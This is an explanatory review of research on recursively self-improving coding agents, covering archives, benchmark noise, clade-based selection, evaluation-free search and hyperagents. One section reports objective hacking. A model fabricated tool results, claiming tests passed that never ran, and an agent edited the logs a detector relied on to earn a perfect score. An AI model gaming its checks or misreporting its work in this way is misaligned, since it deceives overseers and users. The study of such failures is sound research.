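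An archive also lets the search try the same idea several times. Zhang and colleagues found that different versions of a finer-grained editing tool could lead to very different scores. If one version scores poorly, the search can return to the parent agent and try another.

To find out how much this matters, they removed or changed one part of the DGM at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
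|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, the search achieved almost nothing, because every agent had to build on the one before it, however bad it was. The version that always branches from the best agent, as SICA does, did much better, but still finished about 10 points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. The full DGM gained those points by sometimes choosing a weaker parent.

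To test the value of self-modification, one version of the DGM keeps the editor fixed, so the starting agent edits every parent, as in Automated Design of Agentic Systems. Its gains on SWE-bench came early and then tapered off, but its score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the editor to improve. The 11-point difference is the evidence that better agents are also better at editing agents.

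Zhang and colleagues measure editing ability more directly, by the share of child agents that could still edit code. This share was 51.3% in the full DGM and 32.5% in each of two variants, one with a fixed editor and one without an archive. Even in the full system, nearly half of the child agents could no longer edit code, which would soon have ended a search that could not go back to an earlier version.

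Chance probably does not explain all of these differences. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot, it averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so even the closest alternative scored well below the usual range. But a SWE-bench run of the full DGM cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for either the version with a fixed editor or the version without an archive, so extra spending may account for some of the lead.

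### Transfer to other models and tasks

An agent could raise its score by adapting to the quirks of one model or one benchmark. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent from each search in settings that the search had not used, and compared it with the starting agent.

| Search that produced the agent | New setting | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
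| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent from the SWE-bench search transferred well. On Polyglot, it scored close to the 30.7% reached by the agent whose search had used Polyglot tasks. It also did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in its search. In the starting agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 19.0% of the tasks, so that agent's simple tools had apparently kept the model from using most of its ability.

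The agent from the Polyglot search transferred less well. It gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench and little more than one point with either Claude model on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues present all of these results as evidence of general improvements, but the gains with the Claude models on Polyglot are too small to show much more than that the new code did no harm. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a single file from scratch, so a search based on them is less likely to produce tools for finding and changing code across a large project, which may explain the modest gain on SWE-bench.

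Zhang and colleagues also ran a search that used only the Python tasks in Polyglot. Its best agent did slightly better on Python than an agent from the usual search and somewhat worse in the other languages, where it still scored far above both the starting agent and Aider. Better file editing and repeated attempts are useful in any programming language, so one would expect this result if the search had found general coding tools.

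### What stayed fixed

Python is a general-purpose language, so in principle an agent can rewrite itself into any program. In the experiments, four parts of the system lay outside its control:

- the weights of all the models
- the archive rule, which covers both the choice of parents and the test for admitting children
- the evaluator, including the tasks, their tests and the thresholds between stages
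- the diagnosis step, in which o1 reads the records of a failure and writes the instructions for the next improvement

SICA's saturation suggests that fixed weights limit what new agent code can achieve. Tailin Zhou's later *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for agents built on one frozen model and tested in a collection of text-based games. Rewriting the agent code brought large gains in several moderately difficult games but none in the hardest, NetHack. Zhou attributes this failure both to the model, which lacked the necessary ability, and to the game, which gave too little feedback to guide the search.

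In Zhou's system, the model can also rewrite the archive rule, which is the strategy for choosing a starting version and deciding which new versions to keep. It cannot change the outermost control program, the evaluation, or the division of tasks into training and test sets. Zhang and colleagues leave changes to the DGM's archive rule for future work.

Keeping the evaluator separate stops an agent from editing the tests directly, but the agent may still get a score it does not deserve, as one did in a side experiment that Sakana AI describes.

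The fixed diagnosis step matters most for the claim that the DGM improves its own ability to improve. Choosing a good change and carrying it out are different skills, and the agents practised only the second, because the same o1 model with the same instructions always decided what they should work on. The 11-point advantage over a fixed editor therefore shows that the agents became better at implementing improvements another model had proposed. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting an agent diagnose its own failures. They used o1 because they found it better at reasoning than the other models available at the time.

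## What a higher benchmark score shows

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) started with an agent that solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks and ended with one that solved 50.0%. Anyone who wants to use the new agent, or let it keep modifying itself, needs to know whether it would do as well on other tasks, whether its descendants are likely to be better still, and whether it does what the benchmark's designers wanted. A score is evidence about all three, but it can be misleading about any of them.

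### Luck and selection

A benchmark score estimates an agent's success rate from a limited number of tasks. If the true rate is p and the agent attempts n tasks with independent outcomes, the typical distance between the score and the true rate is the standard error:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the standard error of the score is √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or 6.3 percentage points, on 60 tasks and 3.5 points on 200. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so the agent could easily score anywhere from 27% to 53% on 60 tasks and from 33% to 47% on 200. The DGM tests an agent on another 140 tasks only if it scores above 40% on the first 60. An agent with a true rate of 35% has about a one-in-six chance of scoring that high.

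A search makes the problem worse because it picks out the best of many versions. Suppose 80 agents all have a true rate of 40%, so that no edit has helped or hurt. If their results are independent, the highest of the 80 scores will on average be about 2.43 standard errors above the true rate:

0.40 + 2.43 × 0.063 ≈ 0.55

The search would appear to have gained 15 points even though no agent had improved. With 200 tasks per agent, the false gain would be about 8 points. In the DGM's main run, only about half of the new agents could still edit code and went on to the 60 tasks. The best score among 40 equally good agents would average about 54%.

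These figures overstate the effect, because the agents in a DGM search all attempt the same tasks with the same model. Every version solves some of the tasks and no version solves some others, so luck affects only the tasks in between. If pᵢ is the chance of solving task i, a score on a fixed set of tasks varies from run to run with a standard error of

SE = (1/n) × √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

Suppose all the agents solve the same 18 of the 60 tasks, fail the same 30, and have a 50% chance of solving each of the other 12. The true rate is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 2.9 points, and the best of 80 equally good agents would score about 47%.

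Sharing tasks also creates the risk that an edit may suit only those 60 tasks, for example by handling an oddity of one software project that supplies several of them. The gain would then reappear every time the agent was rerun on the same tasks. A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in the search, so lucky results are unlikely to recur, and an edit that suits only the old tasks no longer helps.

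The DGM gained 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in its search and, by a rough calculation, about 14 points on the other 175. Its best agent solved 38.0% of the search tasks (19) and 30.7% of all 225 (69). If it solved the same 19 again in the full run, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same arithmetic gives the starting agent 14.3%. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports a similar drop from the search tasks to the full benchmark for its own search method, SIFT. With one model, SIFT's best agent solved 38% of the 50 search tasks and 31.1% of the full benchmark.

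The DGM's 30-point rise on SWE-bench is too large to be luck, at more than eight standard errors on 200 tasks. Two restricted versions of the DGM scored 39.0% and 39.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A held-out test measures one agent, so researchers have to repeat the whole search to measure a search method, since a second run may take a different path. Fu and colleagues ran SIFT four times with o3-mini as the coding model, and the resulting agents solved between 32.0% and 35.6% of Polyglot's 225 tasks. Chance alone could produce a spread of this size. All four did better than the DGM's 30.7%, but SIFT used a different model to write its edits, so the search method may not explain the whole difference.

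Even with held-out tasks, the model may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training. Zhang and colleagues think this is likely for SWE-bench, which is public and widely used, and less likely for Polyglot. The starting agent runs on the same model and has the same advantage, so prior exposure probably distorts the scores themselves more than the difference between two agents' scores.

### Scores and descendants

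The DGM favours high-scoring agents as parents on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption by comparing agents' scores with the later success of their descendants. They call an agent's potential for further improvement its metaproductivity. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the measures that the DGM and SICA use to guide their searches had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with metaproductivity (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). Some low-scoring agents had much more successful descendants than some high-scoring agents did.

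The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its family. A clade, a term that Wang and colleagues take from the biologist Julian Huxley, consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. Let T be the current archive, drawn as a family tree, and T_end the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_end, a) is the clade of agent a in that final tree, and U(a′) is the success rate of agent a′. If the search can identify its best agent correctly, clade metaproductivity is

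CMP(T, a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in C(T_end, a) ]

This is the expected success rate of the best agent in the clade at the end of the search. It depends on versions that do not exist yet, so the HGM estimates it from the results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

A new agent has no descendants, so its estimate is its own score. As it gains descendants, their results count more toward the estimate. In the following example, two agents and their children have each attempted 60 tasks.

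| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved by the agent | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) |
| Tasks solved by its two children | 21 and 24 | 30 and 33 |
| Tasks solved by the clade | 75 of 180 | 87 of 180 |
| Estimated CMP | 41.7% | 48.3% |

The DGM's formula would select A over B about 65% of the time because A has the higher score and both have two children. The HGM would usually select B.

It chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing effort between options whose value is uncertain. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a distribution of plausible success rates,

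Beta(τ(1 + successes), τ(1 + failures))

with the successes and failures counted across the clade. The agent with the highest draw writes the next version. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so a barely tested clade sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself. The factor τ grows during the search, which makes the draws less variable and concentrates the remaining effort on the strongest clades. With τ = 1, B's draw would be higher than A's about 90% of the time.

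Wang and colleagues also separate the creation of agents from their testing. In the DGM, a new agent that passes its first check attempts a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The HGM assigns one task at a time, again by Thompson sampling but this time using each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when

N^α ≥ number of agents in the archive

where N is the number of task attempts so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, for example, 800 attempts allow about 55 agents. Strong agents receive more tests, so their results have more weight in the clade's average. This partly makes up for the difference between the average, which the HGM calculates, and the best descendant, which the definition refers to.

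The HGM's rule for choosing the final agent also accounts for luck. It ranks agents by a chosen percentile of each one's plausible success rates. If the percentile is low, an agent that solved 3 of 4 tasks ranks below one that solved 40 of 60, because after only four tasks the first agent's true rate could be far lower than 75%.

The best evidence for the HGM is the correlation between its estimate and metaproductivity, which was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. The final scores are less decisive because the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance. On the 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the HGM's best agent solved 34 (56.7%), while the agents from the SICA and DGM searches solved 30 (50.0%) and 32 (53.3%). The saving in computation is clearer, as the HGM used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. Its best agent, found in a search with GPT-5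 mini, was also run with the larger GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks. There it matched the best officially checked results of human-designed agents.

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a program with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The setting assumes that only the final agent's success counts, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of the budget and that each self-modification uses one unit of it. These assumptions remove much of the original difficulty, since Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and must spend its own computing time searching for proofs. The theorem also applies only to the true CMP, so it gives no guarantee for an estimate based on a few hundred results.

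Fu and colleagues object that the HGM tests agents on different random selections of tasks, so an agent that happens to get easy ones scores high by chance. SIFT instead tests every agent that passes a short check on the same 50 tasks. A model judge compares the agents' code to decide which to test first. The judge's errors can mislead the search, but ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while a 50-task test costs about $6. In their comparison on the full Polyglot benchmark, SIFT reached 31.1% in 224 processor hours and the HGM reached 30.5% in 347. The scores are practically the same, so SIFT's advantage there was using less processor time.

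### More evidence for each edit

The DGM and the HGM both base each edit on a record of one failed task. A pass or fail result gives little information about why an agent failed, and even a full record may show a chance failure that will not recur. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the HGM's method of choosing parents but sometimes gives the editor two records to compare. These can come from one agent's attempts at different tasks, which helps the editor recognise a recurring fault, or from two agents' attempts at the same task. If one of the two agents succeeded, the editor can look for what it did differently and adapt that behaviour for the agent that failed.

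A small calculation shows why this could help. Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. An editor that knows only this and picks a part at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding the faulty one. Suppose the agent also fails a second task, which shares only two of those parts with the first. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of the two shared parts, so the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple mathematical model of agents. The proof depends on the comparison being sound, because if the failures had different causes, the shared parts might contain neither fault.

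The Mendel Gödel Machine paper compares its method with the HGM, using the same model, 200 task attempts and 24 new versions for each. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the HGM's best agent 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 78.3%. The last two scores differ by three tasks. The gap was much larger on a similar-sized set of Polyglot tasks, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, the HGM 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine 93.2%.

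Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent searches they could run. One of their results suggests that scores can differ by several points between searches. When they removed the comparisons between agents but kept those between tasks, their method scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than the HGM's 77.9%, even though it still gave the editor information that the HGM does not use.

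The most informative test ran the agents from the Polyglot searches, unchanged, on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from large software projects, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the HGM's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers projects in various programming languages, the scores were 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%. The HGM had gained 27 points on the tasks in its search but almost nothing on these two benchmarks. The HGM's gains held up better when Liu and colleagues kept the benchmark and changed the model. An agent that the HGM had developed on SWE-bench Verified with a Qwen model scored 70.0% on the same benchmark with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 45.0% for the starting agent.

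### A search without task scores

If scores are expensive, noisy and specific to one benchmark, a search might do better without them. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried this with a system called ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate. Each of its ten rounds has four steps:

1. A model reads the agent's current code, identifies weaknesses and proposes seven separate improvements.
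2. The agent makes each improvement in its own copy of the code, which produces seven children of the same parent.
3. Fixed programs check that each child works at a basic level and exclude those that fail.
4. The agent compares the remaining children's code, chooses features that work well together and writes them into a single new version. If this version passes a stricter check, it replaces the parent.

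In one round, for example, a child learned to report whether a command had failed but still stalled when a command produced a lot of output. Another child could read any amount of output but did not report failures. The combined version did both. In a small test, it returned all 100,000 lines of output and the correct error code. A rule that kept only the better child would have lost one of these features.

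No child agent attempts a benchmark task during the search. Ren and colleagues tested the final agents afterwards and compared them with agents from DGM and HGM searches that had used results from the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. All three methods began with the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The scores are averages over three searches per method.

| | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Task attempts during search | Hours |
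|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the three methods scored within two tasks of each other. ELITE cost about $8 per search, compared with $45 for the DGM and $30 for the HGM. Running time depends partly on how many processes each system ran in parallel, so it is a less reliable comparison than the number of task attempts.

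The DGM and the HGM used SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, so their scores on that benchmark are not held-out results. Both gained more than 26 points there and hardly changed on the other benchmarks. ELITE did not use those tasks, so its 85.6% is a held-out result. It also improved on the other benchmarks, but by far less, which suggests that the starting agent had weaknesses that mattered most on SWE-bench Pro. Part of the DGM's and the HGM's large gains may therefore come from real fixes to the same weaknesses.

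Ren and colleagues also compared selection by score with integration more directly. They replaced the fourth step with a test of all seven children on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best one. The final agent did better than ELITE's on SWE-bench Pro, with 91.7%, but worse on the other two benchmarks, with 70.0% and 62.0%. The 62.0%, on Polyglot, was slightly below the starting agent's 64.0%. One would expect this pattern if selection by score favours edits that suit the benchmark, although it comes from a single search.

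The results were less clear with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The starting agent scored 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and ELITE raised this to 45.6%, compared with 50.0% for the DGM and 48.3% for the HGM. ELITE again did best on the other two benchmarks, but the HGM also gained 6 and 8 points on them, so a search that uses scores can also produce improvements that transfer.

ELITE still depends on checks, even though none of them measures how well an agent solves tasks. The check on the seven children requires that:

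- the edit is not empty and changes only permitted files
- the edited program compiles and loads its tools
- any new software it needs follows the rules for installation

The stricter check on the combined version also runs the agent through a few prepared situations to confirm that every tool call receives a reply, that messages are in the right order and that the agent stops within a set limit. When Ren and colleagues removed both checks, the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, slightly lower than before any self-modification. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the averages fell to 51.3% and 45.3%, far below the starting agent's scores. Simple tests of whether the program works were therefore essential, and they are easy to write because the agent is software.

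ELITE also relies on judgements that people made earlier. The model learned during training what good code looks like, and its instructions list common mistakes in agent design to avoid, such as adding one full attempt after another. This guidance was apparently enough for ELITE to find large improvements in a simple agent with obvious faults. Ren and colleagues expect that later progress may depend more on how an agent behaves on real tasks, which is harder to judge from its code.

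The experiment shows that a search can run without benchmark scores, but a benchmark was still needed afterwards to find out whether the search had worked. In one search, later tests showed that the agent rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over five accepted updates, but two of those updates had made it worse, even though both had passed ELITE's checks. In the first successful round, six of the seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. It is unclear why six different edits each seemed to add about 20 points. Either the starting agent had several faults with similar effects, or its own score was low by chance. Researchers could not have discovered the regressions, the failed child or the unexplained similarity in gains from ELITE's checks alone.

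### A perfect score without the wanted improvement

Testing on held-out tasks cannot fix a measure that leaves out part of what people want. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the DGM to stop agents from inventing tool results. In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its output without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, but it had not run any.

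The researchers ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new score, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a record free of invented tool use. It could earn up to 1 more for using tools in all of the model's calls, but only if it had achieved the first goal. To detect invented tool use, the evaluator looked for special markers that the agent's own code wrote whenever it ran a tool.

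One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a genuine but incomplete solution. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and it removed claims of tool use from the model's output when no tool had run. Another agent scored the full 2.0 after only two modifications, although the model made false claims as often as before. The agent had altered the records the detector relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector missed the false claims.

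Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It happened even when they hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and it was more frequent when they left the code visible. Keeping the evaluator outside the code that the agent could edit was also not enough, because the evaluator relied on records that the agent produced. A safer design would have collected those records in a part of the system that the agent could not change.

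Testing this agent on more tasks would not have exposed the hack. A score that is high by luck tends to fall on new tasks, but this agent would probably have kept its perfect score on a thousand of them, because the same detector would have failed every time. The change would then have passed any statistical test for improvement, however strict. Exposing the hack requires a different kind of evidence, such as a second measure that does not depend on the agent's own records, or a person who reads the code.

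The case is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Zhang and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A score reflects the quality people want plus an error, and a self-improving system that searches for the highest score selects for both. If an edit that increases the error is easier to find than one that improves the quality, the search will tend to find it first. Here the hack took two modifications, and no legitimate solution reached the same score in 150 iterations.

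Even when an agent doesn't hack a benchmark, the score can miss part of the quality of its work. Tests on coding tasks check whether a program behaves correctly, but people also want changes that are safe and easy to maintain. In the ELITE experiments, one version of the agent reviewed its work before submitting it and removed three stray files containing 15,710 lines, a difference that a developer reading the submission would have noticed. The submission passed, but Ren and colleagues had no separate score for the version with the stray files, so they could not say whether the clean-up affected the result.

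The other edit made a file-editing tool more tolerant of small errors in the text to be replaced. This helped when the only difference was a few spaces at the end of a line. But in a small test, when the agent tried to replace a setting called "timeout_s", which did not exist, the tool changed "timeout_ms" instead. A tool like this could raise a benchmark score by completing more edits while occasionally damaging a user's code. The combined version of the agent tolerated only differences in trailing spaces and rejected the mistaken edit.

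Zhang and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify such flaws over successive generations if its benchmark does not measure safety or robustness. They consider a higher score necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is better, and they record every modification so that people can review it. Their main SWE-bench search produced 80 new agents. A small team could inspect that many, but the work grows with each new agent.

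## Why coding is a special case, and what happens outside it

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses a benchmark score in two ways. The score measures how well an agent solves coding tasks, and the system also treats it as a sign of how well the agent can modify itself. The second use depends on a short argument:

1. An agent modifies itself by editing a codebase, so self-modification is a coding task.
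2. The benchmark measures how well an agent does coding tasks.
3. An agent with a higher score is therefore better at modifying itself.

The argument fails if the agent's job isn't coding. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this limitation in *Hyperagents*, released in March 2026 and revised that November.

### How far the argument holds

Self-modification is a coding task whatever the agent's job is, because it means editing the agent's code. But working out what to change is a separate skill. The DGM used another model for this, and a coding benchmark does not test it directly.

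SWE-bench and Polyglot measure coding, so the conclusion is roughly right for a coding agent. However, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score only weakly predicts its descendants' later success. *RSI-Env* (2026) also reports that, in a test environment where agents modify their own code and train models, using a stronger outside system to make the improvements did not consistently lead to better results.

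Modifying its own code may also make an agent better at coding. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes agents that revise themselves using only the records of their earlier self-modifications, without attempting any benchmark tasks during the search. The hypothesis is that self-modification is useful practice because it involves reading unfamiliar code, diagnosing failures, making changes and checking their effects, all of which a coding agent needs to do in its ordinary work.

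Zhang and colleagues give poetry as an example of a task where getting better does not necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code. Suppose readers score a poetry agent's work from 0 to 10, and an edit makes the agent write five drafts and keep the best. Its score rises from 5 to 7. Its file-editing tool and its way of reading logs haven't changed, so it is just as likely as its parent to make a bad edit. The DGM's rule would still choose it as a parent more often. An edit that improved the poems but slightly damaged the editing tool could also make the agent more likely to be chosen.

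Coding has two separate advantages for self-improvement, because programs can check the results and practice at coding is also practice at self-modification. Poetry would lack the second advantage even if there were a perfect way to score poems, since the scores would not measure skill at editing code.

### One program for both jobs

Researchers could add another agent to improve the meta agent. But they would have to write that agent by hand, and its fixed design would limit the system in the same way, as would the design of any further agent added to improve that one.

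Zhang and colleagues instead put the task agent and the meta agent into a single program, which they call a hyperagent, and let the meta agent edit all of it, including itself. They built this into the DGM and named the result DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H. The difference shows in how each system produces a new version. The DGM takes two steps:

i = Instruct(a)

a′ = a.Modify(a, i)

Instruct is the handwritten step that turns the records of a failed task into an instruction i, and no agent can change it. DGM-H takes one step:

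a′ = a.Modify(a, A)

The program a reads the archive A, decides what to change, and can rewrite the code that makes this decision.

The first hyperagent is deliberately crude. Its task agent makes one call to the model and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell tool and a file editor, can look up earlier results, and is given the number of iterations remaining. The meta agent's instruction is a single sentence telling it to modify any part of the codebase.

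The meta agent can then rewrite any of this code, including how it extracts an answer from the model's output and the number and order of model calls. The model, the tasks, the evaluator and the number of iterations stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in one side experiment. That rule differs from the DGM's mainly in its midpoint. The DGM set it at 0.5, while DGM-H uses the average of the three highest scores in the archive, so a score of 0.4 can count as strong early in a search and weak later.

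### Four domains, each with a ready-made check

| Domain | What the agent produces | What supplies the score | Training, validation and test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (Polyglot) | Edits to a code repository | Prepared test suites | 60, none, 165 |
| Paper review | "Accept" or "reject" for a machine-learning paper | Stored conference decisions | 100, 100, 100 |
| Robot reward design | A reward function for training a simulated robot | A physics simulator | 1 task run 6 times, none, 1 task run 6 times |
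| Maths grading | One of four grades for a solution to an Olympiad-level problem | Stored grades from human experts | 100, 100, 100 |

Zhang and colleagues included paper review because it has no objective right answer and reviewers often disagree. The experiment, however, treated the conference's decision on each paper as the right answer. In all four domains, a program could score every new version without asking anyone for a new judgement. DGM-H therefore still needs an automatic evaluator, although the task no longer has to resemble coding.

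In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that 65 worked in domains with verifiable results. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), how results are verified limits such systems more than the subject area does.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times in each experiment and report the median with a 95% interval, calculated by resampling the five results. With so few runs, such an interval in practice stretches from the worst run to the best.

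### Coding gains without an advantage over the DGM

On Polyglot, DGM-H used the same models and the same number of iterations (80) as the DGM. Its score on the 50 search tasks rose from 0.140 to 0.340 (0.300–0.380). On the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used, its score rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (0.231–0.280).

The DGM's best agent reached 0.307 on the full benchmark, higher than any of the five DGM-H runs, but it also started higher, at 0.142. Zhang and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which seems fair. DGM-H got comparable results without an instruction step designed for coding. An editable meta agent brought no clear advantage, as one would expect if coding practice already helps an agent modify itself.

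### Paper review and robot rewards

In the next experiment, each search ran for 100 iterations and covered paper review and robot reward design together. Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the agents and wrote the reward functions, while GPT-4o judged the papers. One search used about 84 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), including 33 million for self-modification.

The table gives scores on the held-out test tasks, with intervals in brackets.

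| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
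| Existing handmade solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates what the agents learned. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in a format that the evaluator could not read, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from fixing this. A more useful baseline is about 50%, because one version of the agent accepted 99% of the papers and judged 49% of them correctly, so agents could reach roughly that level without telling good papers from bad. From that baseline, the gain is about 21 points. The best run of the original DGM scored 0.510, so it had probably done little more than fix the format.

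The handmade solution for paper review was the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, a system that writes and assesses research papers. Its score of 0.630 is within the range of DGM-H's five runs. A single agent's score on 100 papers also has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so DGM-H's 8-point lead is weak evidence at best that it reviews papers better.

The agents did find real faults in their own work. In one search, generation 55 judged 63% of the papers correctly but was too harsh, accepting only a quarter of all the papers. Generation 66 accepted 94%, and accuracy fell to 52%. In its saved notes, the meta agent blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt. It then wrote explicit grounds for rejection and told the task agent to reject borderline papers by default.

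All of this measures agreement with past decisions, which is different from writing a good review. The papers came from conferences held between 2023 and 2025. Their decisions are public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them during training. Zhang and colleagues say that controlling for this would strengthen the experiment.

Robot reward design is a cleaner test of whether an agent can handle a new task. The agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. A learning algorithm uses the score to train the robot, and the simulator measures the resulting behaviour. During the search, agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the test, they had to write one that would get the robot's torso as high as possible.

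The obvious reward, for height, produces a robot that stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348. A robot can score higher by jumping, but it has to crouch first, so the reward must encourage a movement that briefly lowers the torso. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, while the customised DGM's agents often got no further than standing and had a median score of 0.348. However, the experiment covers only one robot and two tasks, and it is closer to coding than paper review is, because the reward function is a short Python program.

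### What the customised DGM reveals

The original DGM's scores of zero are weaker evidence about the missing link than they appear. Its instruction step prompts a model to improve the agent's coding ability after reading a GitHub issue, a patch and private test results, none of which suits paper review. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the step to cover general tasks and a separate task agent, the scores rose to 0.590 and 0.348. DGM-H scored higher than this customised DGM, but the difference is not statistically significant in either domain. With five runs per method, a real difference could easily go undetected.

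The customised DGM improved even though its score no longer measured skill at editing code. This is possible because a capable coding model can make useful changes to a task agent without getting any better at making them. Outside coding, a search can still raise task scores, but a higher score is no longer a reason to expect an agent to be better at producing improvements.

On this reading, the hyperagents did for themselves roughly what people had done for the DGM by rewriting its instructions. That is a more modest result than the comparison with the original DGM suggests, but it could save a lot of work for anyone applying the method to many domains.

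DGM-H with a fixed meta agent did badly partly because the joint search gave an agent that failed a short first check in either domain zero for all its remaining tasks in both. An agent that wrote good reward functions but badly formatted reviews therefore got almost no credit. The fixed meta agent also started with a one-sentence instruction, so a better handwritten one might have narrowed the gap.

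### Testing the meta agent separately

DGM-H outperformed the version with a fixed meta agent, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that its meta agent improved. The comparison shows that letting the meta agent change helped over a whole search, but it cannot show that a later meta agent is better than an earlier one, because the two worked on different task agents.

Chen and colleagues explain the difficulty with an example. Suppose any meta agent gains 0.1 starting from task agent A and 0.8 starting from task agent B. If an early meta agent works on A and a later one works on B, the second gain is eight times the first, even though the two meta agents are equally good. Longer records of the same kind would not help, because they would never show the early meta agent working on B. Lu likewise argues that comparing improvers requires common starting states.

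Improvement@k, or imp@k, measures how much a fixed meta agent can raise a task agent's test score in k attempts. If two meta agents start from the same task agent and have the same budget, the one with the higher imp@k is the better improver.

Zhang and colleagues used maths grading for this test because no earlier search had included it. From each of five DGM-H searches on paper review and robots, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most. For each candidate i, they calculated

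G(i) = average of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

over all its descendants j, where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between the two. An agent that scores 0.40, with children at 0.50 and 0.40 and a grandchild at 0.60, has a G of 0.044. The factor 0.6^d gives more credit for quick improvements than for those many generations later.

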